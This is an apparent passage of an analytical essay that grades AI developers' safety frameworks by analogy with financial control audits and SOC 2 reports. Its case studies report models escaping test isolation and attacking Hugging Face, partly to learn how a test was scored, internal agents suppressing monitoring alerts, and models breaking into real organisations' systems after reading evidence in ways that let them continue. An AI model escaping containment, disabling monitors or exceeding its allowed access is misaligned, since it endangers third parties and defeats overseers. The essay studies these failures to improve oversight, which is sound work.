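Another shortfall was that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. A model's score could then understate what a determined user could get it to do. Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate to be low and said it was now tracking these gaps. As with the trainee's approvals, staff performed the control, but not as well as its purpose required.

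Finally, the old policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in a model's scale, but the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish it. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It updated the policy to note the problem. The indicator for difficulty is meant to detect cases like this, where a company has written down something it doesn't yet know how to do.

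Anthropic judged that all four failures posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Its candour is useful because an outsider could hardly have discovered that an evaluation lacked a prompting technique. But the company decided where to look and how serious each failure was, and it did not say how many requirements it had checked, so readers cannot calculate a deviation rate. In March 2026 it published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which gives employees an informal way to ask about possible violations. This should help with monitoring if they use it.

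### Allegations against OpenAI

In a letter of 4 August 2026 about the incident involving Hugging Face, state attorneys general (2026) quoted a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models. If the report is right, the monitoring failed in operation, however well it was designed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the incident had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

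An earlier dispute, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned what OpenAI's framework required. The model, released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegations of a watchdog group called the Midas Project. The group said that, under the Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. It claimed that OpenAI had therefore violated a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

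OpenAI replied on 10 February that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had already explained its interpretation in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. There it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

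Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that the company should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

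The system card supports the critics on one point. OpenAI acknowledged there that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. In an earlier update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a research category because it was still developing threat models and evaluations for it. On OpenAI's interpretation, whether a safeguard is required depends on a capability that the company cannot yet measure reliably.

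OpenAI also wrote in the system card that its monitoring of models in internal use happens after the fact, and so does not prevent harm as an adequate case for internal safeguards would require. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that this monitoring met the commitment. If OpenAI's reading is correct and the model lacked long-range autonomy, the commitment did not apply and there was no deviation.

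An auditor could not resolve this by inspecting more records of what staff did, because she would first need to know what the control required on 5 February. Evidence from before the release, such as a memo or training material stating the narrower reading, would help OpenAI's case considerably. The company has promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions, which should make later releases easier to judge. But if a developer can settle each ambiguity in its own favour at the time of release, its record may show no deviations, no matter what its staff do.

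## Does the two-part split carry over?

The case for grading AI safety frameworks the way auditors test internal controls has four premises:

1. Design effectiveness and framework effectiveness are both conditional on people following the rules.
2. The quality of the rules and the conduct of the people can come apart, because people can ignore good rules or follow bad ones.
3. Examiners need different evidence to judge the rules and to judge the conduct.
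4. A grader should therefore give each its own grade.

Auditing practice provides good support for the idea that a company's conduct can differ from its rules, but little support for grading the two separately, which needs its own argument.

### Rules that would work if people followed them

The two conditions differ slightly. The PCAOB assumes that competent people follow the rules, while Alaga and colleagues assume only that the company adheres to its framework. Suppose a developer's evaluators run every required test, but so clumsily that they miss a dangerous capability. An auditor would not count this against the design, because competent people would have found it. Alaga and colleagues reach much the same result by treating in-house competence as part of adherence.

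Because effectiveness is conditional, a developer could score well on it with an impractical promise. For example, it might promise not to train any model until someone has formally proved the model safe. Keeping that promise would make the risk very low, but nobody yet knows how to produce such a proof, so the developer would have to stop training models or break the promise.

Homewood and colleagues make a similar split in AI governance between compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are adequate for the risks. An adequacy review is therefore broader than a test of design. If a framework promises only "appropriate" filters and the engineers install weak ones, an adequacy reviewer can fault the developer for them.

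The European Union's code for AI developers, which the European Commission offers as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes at least as close to the auditors' version. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers that sign it to assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think something has gone wrong. One part of the assessment, "Framework adequacy", covers whether the measures suit the risks of the developer's models, now and over the next 12 months. The other, "Framework adherence", covers each failure to follow the framework since the last assessment, the reasons for it, and what the developer must do to keep following the framework. However, developers carry out these assessments themselves.

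### Four combinations

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example of a company following a good rule, at least in part. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Preparedness Framework rules out releasing a model rated "High" risk before safeguards are in place. OpenAI said in its system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached this level in cybersecurity, but was activating the associated safeguards anyway. Acting before the evidence is conclusive is the kind of safety margin that Alaga and colleagues recommend. But this is the company's own account, critics dispute whether it activated all the safeguards the rating required, and activating safeguards doesn't show that they would stop a capable attacker.

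In a later dispute, OpenAI may have had a sensible rule and not followed it. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it rates each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The ratings determine the safeguards. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking California's law. It assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, but the Midas Project objects that this document has no separate assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have rated the models without publishing the ratings, and an examiner with access to its files could find out quickly.

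A developer can also follow a bad rule faithfully. It might promise to monitor every model it has released, and do so, but not monitor models still in training or under test. Auditors would call this gap a deficiency in design. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the gap would matter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation.

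Finally, both the rules and the conduct can be bad. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The state's attorney general alleges that the company tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the allegations are true, the exploitable environment was a fault of design, and the lack of oversight was a fault of operation, provided that OpenAI's own procedures required oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

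The PCAOB's definitions fit this last combination poorly. A failure to carry out a control counts as a deficiency in operation only if the control was well designed, so a badly designed control that competent staff skip is a deficiency in design only. This probably does little harm in an audit of accounts, since the company has to replace the control anyway. A grader of AI safety frameworks should record both faults, because a developer that ignored a poor rule may also ignore its replacement.

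### Different evidence, and often different examiners

In finance, the evidence for design and operation overlaps heavily. AS 2201 lists the same procedures for testing both, but for operation it adds reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the control herself.

The difference is greater for AI. To learn whether a filter was on in March, an examiner needs system logs and a list of the products that should have had it. Logs can't show whether the filter would stop a determined user, so for that she needs skilled people to attack it. Some records serve both purposes. For example, the date on an evaluation shows whether the developer ran it on time, and the content is evidence of what the model can do.

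The two jobs may also need different people. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI. They rate specialist AI evaluation firms the other way round, and suggest that the two kinds of firm could work together.

### Why an average misleads

Financial auditors test both the design and the operation of a company's controls, then publish one opinion on the controls as a whole instead of a separate grade for each part. A single material weakness in either design or operation leads to an adverse opinion, however strong the other controls are.

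A simple model shows what is wrong with averaging. Suppose a framework would remove a share *d* of the risk if the developer followed it, and the developer will follow it with probability *a*. Assume also that the developer follows either the whole framework or none of it, and that an ignored framework removes no risk. The expected share of the risk removed is then *d* × *a*. Three frameworks with the same average can differ considerably:

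| Share removed if followed (*d*) | Probability of adherence (*a*) | Average of the two | Expected share removed (*d* × *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The more lopsided the pair, the lower the product. If *m* is the average, then

$$d \times a = m^2 - \left(\frac{d-a}{2}\right)^2$$

so an average overlooks exactly the loss that comes from the gap between *d* and *a*.

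Separate figures also show a developer what to fix. With *d* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.3, raising adherence by 0.1 increases the share removed from 0.27 to 0.36, while improving the rules by the same amount increases it only to 0.30. A developer could not work this out from a single score, whether it was the average of the two figures (0.6) or their product (0.27).

An ignored framework may still do some good, though, perhaps because writing it taught the staff something. If it removes a share *e* of the risk even when the developer doesn't follow it, the expected share removed becomes *ad* + (1 − *a*)*e*. The 0.6 and 0.6 framework is then expected to remove more risk than the 0.9 and 0.3 framework only if *e* is below 0.3.

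Adherence is rarely all or nothing either, and the lapses may come when the risk is highest. If one of ten releases carries 90% of the total risk, a developer that follows its framework only for the other nine has adhered 90% of the time but removed at most 10% of the risk. For the model to work, *a* has to be the probability that the developer follows its framework when there is real danger.

Alaga and colleagues also advise against a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. In a footnote, they suggest that graders who do want a total could multiply the categories, each with its own weight. Multiplying is better than averaging, but weights used this way don't affect the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's total. Exponents would change the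 order, but the result would no longer be the expected share of risk removed. Letter grades are also not probabilities, so the model is a reason not to average them, but not a formula for combining them.

### Developers write their own rules

Critics can object that the comparison with auditing makes AI developers look better than they should because, unlike audited companies, they set their own standards. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". Alaga and colleagues agree that companies should not decide whether their own frameworks are adequate, and would leave that judgment to governments, with input from academia and civil society.

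The best reply is that companies write their own rules in finance too. A wholesaler, not COSO, decides how large a difference between an order and an invoice should stop a payment. The auditor then judges whether that limit is good enough, using criteria the wholesaler did not write. A grader can do the same for AI by stating what level of risk she considers acceptable and judging the framework against it.

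A grader has to state what level of risk counts as acceptable. For example, a framework that would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 passes if the acceptable level is 1 in 500 and fails if it is 1 in 10,000, so two competent graders could agree on every fact and still give opposite grades. The EU code (Samwald et al.) specifies some risks that every developer must consider and calls for frameworks that are at least state of the art, but it leaves each developer to describe and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk.

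The objection is weaker against a grade for adherence, which needs a clear rule but not an outside standard. According to the founder of the Midas Project, California's law works this way, letting companies set their own rules but requiring them to follow the rules they set. A developer can still keep a perfect record by rewriting a rule before it constrains what the developer does.

### Vague promises are easy to keep

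*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's statement that "where appropriate, we may engage relevant and appropriate external actors". The developer could keep this promise by consulting nobody, and the raters gave it 0% for third-party validation of its risk models. Homewood and colleagues warn that when commitments are this vague, compliance reviews can become box-ticking.

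Separate grades deal with this problem fairly well. The promise would earn nearly full marks for adherence and nearly none for effectiveness. Multiplying the two grades would give a score close to zero, while averaging them would give about half marks. A reader who saw only the adherence grade would be badly misled, which is a good reason for graders never to publish one without the other.

However, vague wording can also make grading impossible. A promise of "appropriate security" might mean excellent security or very little, and a reader can't tell which from the document alone. Homewood and colleagues note that a reviewer might have to report that she cannot determine whether the company complied. They would prefer developers to replace optional clauses with definite conditions. For example, Anthropic's framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its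 final decisions, but could instead have specified when the company must do so.

A developer might be reluctant to make that change. A definite promise is more useful, but the company can be caught breaking it, and California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation. If regulators punish broken promises and ignore weak ones, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. A regulator that checks adherence therefore needs a way to judge effectiveness too, or its checks may gradually make frameworks worse.

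### Rules that leave the decision to judgement

Suppose a framework lets a safety officer approve a release only if she considers the remaining risk acceptable, and she approves a model that turns out to be dangerous. Design and operation are hard to separate here, because the fault may lie in the rule, which gave her no criteria, or in how she applied it.

Auditors face a milder form of the same difficulty. Under AS 2201, a control is riskier when it is complex or depends on significant judgements. The auditor then needs more evidence before relying on it, but still distinguishes between design and operation.

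Reperformance is one way to keep the distinction for AI. The examiner could give the officer's file, without the outcome, to several other qualified people and ask each of them to decide. If they all refuse the release, the officer probably applied the rule badly. If they split evenly, the rule probably doesn't settle the matter, which is a design fault. If they all approve, the evidence in the file may have been poor, which would suggest a problem with the evaluations. But a few experts may share the same blind spot, and people who know they are taking part in an exercise don't feel the pressure of a launch.

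Breaking a judgement into smaller controls also helps, but only up to a point. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example of five controls for keeping a safety case (a reasoned argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. They include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. An examiner can answer yes or no to each control. But all five answers could be yes while the safety case is wrong, so somebody still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

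When a framework leaves nearly everything to discretion, the two grades begin to merge. The framework's effectiveness then depends on who will make the decisions and under what pressure, which is also most of what a grader considers when grading adherence. She would do better to report this overlap than to give two grades based on the same evidence.

### No accounts to check

AS 2201 requires a financial auditor to test every significant claim in the accounts directly, however good the company's controls appear. She might count the stock in the warehouse or ask suppliers what the company owes them. If she finds an error, she has to reconsider how good the controls are.

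AI safety has no equivalent of the operating effectiveness test for rare catastrophes. Suppose a framework is meant to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If it works, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99%. If it does nothing, the chance is still about 90%. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the framework works should be only about 52% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

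Smaller failures can partly fill the gap. Under the EU code, serious incidents and near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk are grounds for an early reassessment of both adequacy and adherence. The Hugging Face incident led some experts to doubt whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. An incident like this can show that a safeguard failed, or was never in place, before the same weakness leads to something much worse.

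But near misses are a poorer check than a stock count, because an auditor chooses which shelves to count, while an examiner of AI safeguards has to wait until something goes wrong and somebody notices. According to California's complaint, as the Associated Press reports, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer with broken monitoring may therefore report fewer near misses than a more careful one. An escape from a test environment is also weak evidence of whether a filter would stop someone who wanted to make a pathogen.

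This objection leaves the adherence grade largely intact, because records can show whether people did what the framework required. It weakens the effectiveness grade, which has to rest on experiments and argument that can't be checked against a reliable count of outcomes. A grader should therefore report the effectiveness grade as a range, which should be wider for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where incidents provide at least some evidence.

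## How serious is a failure? Deficiencies, material weaknesses and letter grades

An examiner who finds a filter switched off, or an evaluation run three days late, has to decide how serious the failure is. Financial auditors sort faults into three grades, and the grade determines who must be told.

| Grade | Meaning | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management |
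| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting | Management and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go unprevented or undetected | Management, the audit committee and, through an adverse opinion, the public |

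Under paragraph .62 of AS 2201, the auditor must assess the severity of every deficiency that comes to her attention, alone and in combination with others. She doesn't have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, so a company with a favourable opinion may still have many of them.

### Grading a fault in the payment system

Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be. "Reasonable possibility" is a low threshold for likelihood, since in accounting it covers anything more than remote. The PCAOB lets auditors judge likelihood without assigning a percentage. They consider, among other things, how easily someone could steal the asset, how much judgement the amount requires, and whether the control depends on other controls. To judge size, they look at how much money passes through the faulty control now and how much the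 company expects later.

For the wholesaler, $2 million is material. Suppose its computer doesn't catch duplicate invoices from overseas suppliers, who bill $1.5 million a year, and nobody checks freight charges, which come to $1 million a year. Neither fault is likely to cause a material error by itself. But both affect payments to suppliers, and together they expose $2.5 million to error, so the auditor has to consider whether the combination is a material weakness. She would also take into account that small errors are often more likely than large ones.

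Another control may compensate for a deficient one. Suppose the company compares its total payments with its suppliers' statements every month and investigates any difference above $100,000. At most $1.2 million a year could go undetected, which is below the material amount. If it investigated only differences above $300,000, up to $3.6 million could go undetected, and the auditor could not rely much on the comparison. Paragraph .68 requires a compensating control to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

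The PCAOB also lists four indicators of a material weakness:

- fraud of any size by senior management
- a correction of a material misstatement in accounts the company has already published
- a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee

It makes sense to include even a small fraud, because a finance chief who falsifies $500 of expenses also has authority over the people who run the controls. Finally, the auditor treats a deficiency as an indicator of a material weakness if prudent officials, conducting their own affairs, might not be satisfied with the controls because of it.

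### Luck does not make a fault less severe

Under paragraph .64, the severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. The wholesaler might receive no duplicate invoices for a year, but its computer would have paid one if it had arrived.

This rule is worth copying for AI. The Next Web reported a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Even if no contractor asked for help with a weapon during the gap, the filters would not have stopped one who did, so a grader should rate the gap by what could have passed through it. The rule also guards against hindsight. Harm is good evidence that harm was possible, but a minor fault doesn't become severe because it led to a freak accident.

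### Averages and weakest links

Under auditing rules, one material weakness rules out a favourable opinion, even for a company with hundreds of good controls. This makes sense because a thief needs only one unguarded route, and strong controls elsewhere don't block it.

Suppose a grader scores two AI developers from 0 to 100 on ten criteria. Developer A gets 95 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, because its filter lets through requests for help with a pathogen. Developer B gets 75 on all ten. A's average is 85.5 and B's is 75, so A ranks higher.

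Giving the filter more weight helps, but less than one might expect. If the tenth criterion has weight *w* and each of the others has weight 1, A's average is

$$\frac{9 \times 95 + w \times 0}{9 + w} = \frac{855}{9 + w}$$

Giving the filter triple weight lowers A's average to about 71, below B's, but 71 still looks respectable. A's average would fall below 50 only if the filter had more than eight times the weight of any other criterion.

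Using the lowest score instead would give A a 0 and B a 75. This is too crude, because A might have got its zero for publishing a summary late. Unlike both methods, the auditor's rule counts a fault as a material weakness only if it could still lead to material harm after she has allowed for compensating controls. If A's filter missed 40% of dangerous requests but a separate identity check missed only 5% of dangerous users, about 2% would get past both, provided the two checks failed independently.

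Averaging letter grades also hides gaps, as an illustrative table by Alaga and colleagues shows. Their scale runs from A, the "gold standard", to F, and a C means that a framework satisfies the core aspects of a criterion. One imaginary framework gets an A for transparency, Bs for empowerment and external scrutiny, a C for robustness, Ds for credibility and compliance, and an E for feasibility. If each letter is worth one point more than the next, the average is exactly a C. Yet the D for credibility means that the framework only partly satisfies the criterion of keeping risks acceptable, and the E for feasibility means that its commitments may be close to impossible to meet.

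The letter grades also partly reward effort. Alaga and colleagues define each grade by how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is commensurate with the stakes. An auditor gives no credit for effort when deciding whether a weakness is material. If a filter doesn't work, users will still get dangerous answers, even if the developer spent years on it.

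### If every developer fails

A pass/fail rule would probably fail every current framework, given the low scores in the 2025 assessment of twelve developers. Regulators then couldn't use the results to decide which company to inspect first. A developer that had reduced five material weaknesses to one would get no credit for it, and a developer that was sure to fail might stop trying to improve.

A government would still learn from such a verdict that no developer meets the standard, which is easy to miss in a ranking that always has a winner. The objection is right that the verdict doesn't distinguish between developers, but lowering the bar until somebody passes would be a poor solution, because "pass" would then mean "better than its rivals" rather than "keeps risks acceptable".

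A grader can publish both an overall opinion, with a list of the material weaknesses behind it, and a letter grade for each criterion. Auditors already do part of this, since an adverse opinion has to identify the material weakness. A developer that fixed four of its five material weaknesses would still fail, but readers could see its progress. A developer might advertise its As and leave out the opinion, so the grader should not give a good letter on any criterion where she has found a material weakness.

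### What "material" could mean for a catastrophe

The obvious threshold for a serious failure is the one Alaga and colleagues use for catastrophic risk, 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs. It would define how large the harm must be, but not how likely. A 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Few people would call a safeguard adequate if it left that much risk, though an accountant might well call a 1% chance remote. Nor can anyone estimate such chances reliably.

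It would be more practical to apply the test at an earlier stage. An examiner could find a material weakness in a safety framework if a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, leaves a reasonable possibility that a model capable of catastrophic harm will escape the developer's control, or reach people who would misuse it, before the developer notices and stops it. She can investigate whether the developer would notice an escape, even if she cannot calculate the chance of a pandemic. She still has to judge which models are capable of catastrophic harm, and evaluations may be misleading.

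The analogy with accounts is strained in other ways. The PCAOB points out that a company can generally overstate a balance by no more than the recorded amount, but could understate it by more. Harm from an AI system is more like an understatement, because no recorded amount limits it. Some AI harms are also irreversible, so a control that finds a problem a week late can be nearly worthless, even though a similar delay might be acceptable in accounting.

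### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, in test environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test would be scored. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the evidence about which safeguards failed comes from OpenAI.

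OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The lack of monitoring was a deficiency in design unless an internal rule already required it. There was probably no such rule, because OpenAI describes the requirement to monitor all such evaluations of its more capable models as new.

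OpenAI had also deliberately left off the protections it applies to its public products, to measure what the models could do. This is defensible in a test of capabilities, but it meant that much more depended on the isolation. The isolation was in place and OpenAI had tested it, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. Since the isolation failed without anyone neglecting it, this was mainly a failure of design. Even without knowing what the flaw is, a designer can assume that one exists and add an independent barrier behind the first, as OpenAI now says it is doing.

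The response to early warnings is harder to classify. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and that there had been some unauthorised internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to fix some of the weaknesses over the next two days, and it restarted the evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detection and response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

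The monitoring tool therefore worked on 27 June. The response failed in operation if OpenAI's plan told staff to stop a run in these circumstances, or in design if the plan left the decision to them without clear criteria. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests a design fault, but it has also promised to improve how it carries out the existing plan. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

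An examiner who knew all this on 7 July should have graded the weakness as severely as one who looked back in August, because it was the same before the attack caused any harm. The deficiencies also have to be assessed together, since the missing monitors mattered far more once the isolation had failed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, but this was too late to count as a compensating control because the attack had ended six days earlier and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

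Under the definition proposed above, the remaining question is whether these models were capable of catastrophic harm. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and limited internal data, which falls far short of $100 billion in damage. But they also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of such systems. A grader could reasonably call this a material weakness based on what similar agents could have done with that access, rather than on the fairly limited damage these agents did.

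### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One model reached several hundred rows of a company's data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

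In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test, and the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to bypass the isolation, because nobody had implemented it. This is a failure of operation, like a payment that goes out because the approver never looked at it.

But there was a design fault behind it. Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, and no routine check caught the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

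Monitoring was too limited to make up for this. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of runs, it would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and with a 1% sample, about a 7% chance. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic gave no sign in its reply that its own systems would ever have caught it. This is close to the PCAOB's indicator about errors that a company's controls would have missed, although Anthropic found the incidents itself once it looked.

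A model's training to behave safely might also count as a compensating control. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the replays it carried on. A grader therefore could not rely on training to contain the next mistake. She also should not treat Anthropic's revision like a restatement of accounts, because Anthropic had published its first view within a week of finding the incidents, and punishing such corrections would discourage them.

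Some newer safeguards look more promising. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the malicious software, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

There is good reason to call Anthropic's weakness material as it stood in July, though the grade is closer to the borderline than in OpenAI's case. Under paragraph .66, auditors consider the activity they expect in future periods. Anthropic had run four different models in these unsealed environments without noticing, and it would probably have tested more capable ones in the same way. The models' behaviour alone might support only a significant deficiency, since Anthropic emphasises that each run involved a single model pursuing its assigned task, with no coordination and no attempt to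 hide what it had done. This grade rests on the company's own account. METR has agreed to investigate independently, but its November report on Anthropic is separate from that inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

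## SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports as analogues

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards comes from the companies themselves. Technology companies that hold other people's data face a similar problem, because customers cannot inspect their computers. Many therefore pay an independent accounting firm to examine their controls and write a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes it as the report that most online software companies and data centres are asked for during the sales process. A Type I report covers the design of the controls, and a Type II report also covers their operation.

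### What a SOC 2 report contains

Suppose the wholesaler keeps its customer records with a cloud storage company and asks for its SOC 2 report. The accounting firm will have judged the storage company against the trust services criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. According to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), examiners can use them to evaluate both design and operating effectiveness. The criteria fall into five categories:

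- **Security:** the company protects its systems and data against unauthorised access.
- **Availability:** the system is running when customers need it, as the company promised.
- **Processing integrity:** the system processes data completely and accurately.
- **Confidentiality:** the company protects information that it has agreed to keep confidential.
- **Privacy:** the company collects, uses and deletes personal information in line with its privacy notice.

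Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company decides whether to include the other four.

*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) sets out the parts of a Type II report. The company's management describes the system and asserts in writing that the description is fair, the controls were suitably designed, and the controls operated effectively. The auditor gives her opinion on the same three claims and describes her tests of the controls and the results.

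For example, the storage company may have a rule to close departing employees' accounts within a day. The auditor checks 25 departures and finds one account that stayed open for nine days. She lists the test and the deviation, even if she concludes that the controls as a whole were effective. The wholesaler can then judge whether the lapse matters, which it could not do from the favourable opinion alone.

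### A date is not the same as design only

In a Type I report, the auditor gives her opinion as of a single date, and only on the description and the design. On 30 June she would confirm that the storage company has a procedure for closing accounts and that the procedure would work if staff followed it. She would not test whether they followed it in March. But she must check the description against the system the company has built. If it includes a procedure that doesn't exist, it does not fairly present the system.

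A Type II report covers the system description and the design of the controls throughout a period, as well as how the controls operated. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, gives a minimum period of three months and a typical period of six to twelve months. *SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm PBMares, recommends Type I for startups that need to show compliance quickly to close a deal.

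A Type I report refers to a date and leaves out operation, but an opinion "as of" a date can cover operation too. A Sarbanes-Oxley opinion on internal control refers to the last day of the company's fiscal year, and the PCAOB's AS 2201 requires the auditor to test operation as well as design. The auditor can't conclude that a control was effective on 31 December without evidence that it had been working for some time before.

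| | What the opinion refers to | Does the auditor test operation? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | A date | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A date, the end of the fiscal year | Yes, for long enough to support an opinion at that date |
| SOC 2 Type II | A period | Yes, throughout the period |

The difference between the last two rows matters when a company repairs a control during the year. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor can disregard the faulty version once its replacement has run long enough to test, but a Type II auditor reporting on the whole year would have to disclose the months of failure. Type II is the better model for AI safeguards because a late repair may not undo the harm.

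### Type I and Type II reports on a safety framework

A grader who works only from a published safety framework does less than a Type I auditor. She may read that a developer filters requests about pathogens and judge that such a filter would be good enough, but nobody has confirmed that the filter exists. A framework also consists largely of statements about what the developer will do, whereas management's assertion in a SOC 2 report is about what the company has already done, so it can be false when managers make it.

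An examiner could fill both gaps by borrowing the structure of a SOC 2 report:

| Part | Type I, as of 30 June | Type II, for the year to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The models, products and internal uses covered, with the thresholds, evaluations and safeguards in place for each | The same, with every significant change during the year |
| Management's assertion | The description is accurate, and the safeguards would keep risk below a stated level if staff carried them out | The same for the whole year, and staff did carry them out |
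| Examiner's opinion | Whether management's claims are right as of 30 June | Whether they are right for the whole year |
| Tests of operation | None | Each test, the number of cases and every deviation |

For a Type II report, the examiner would check the filter's settings and logs for the whole year in every channel, including any that only contractors use, because that was where Anthropic's filters were missing.

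She would also need criteria for what level of risk is acceptable, which the trust services criteria do not supply. But the format does not depend on those criteria. In a related AICPA examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme, the examiner may use other suitable criteria.

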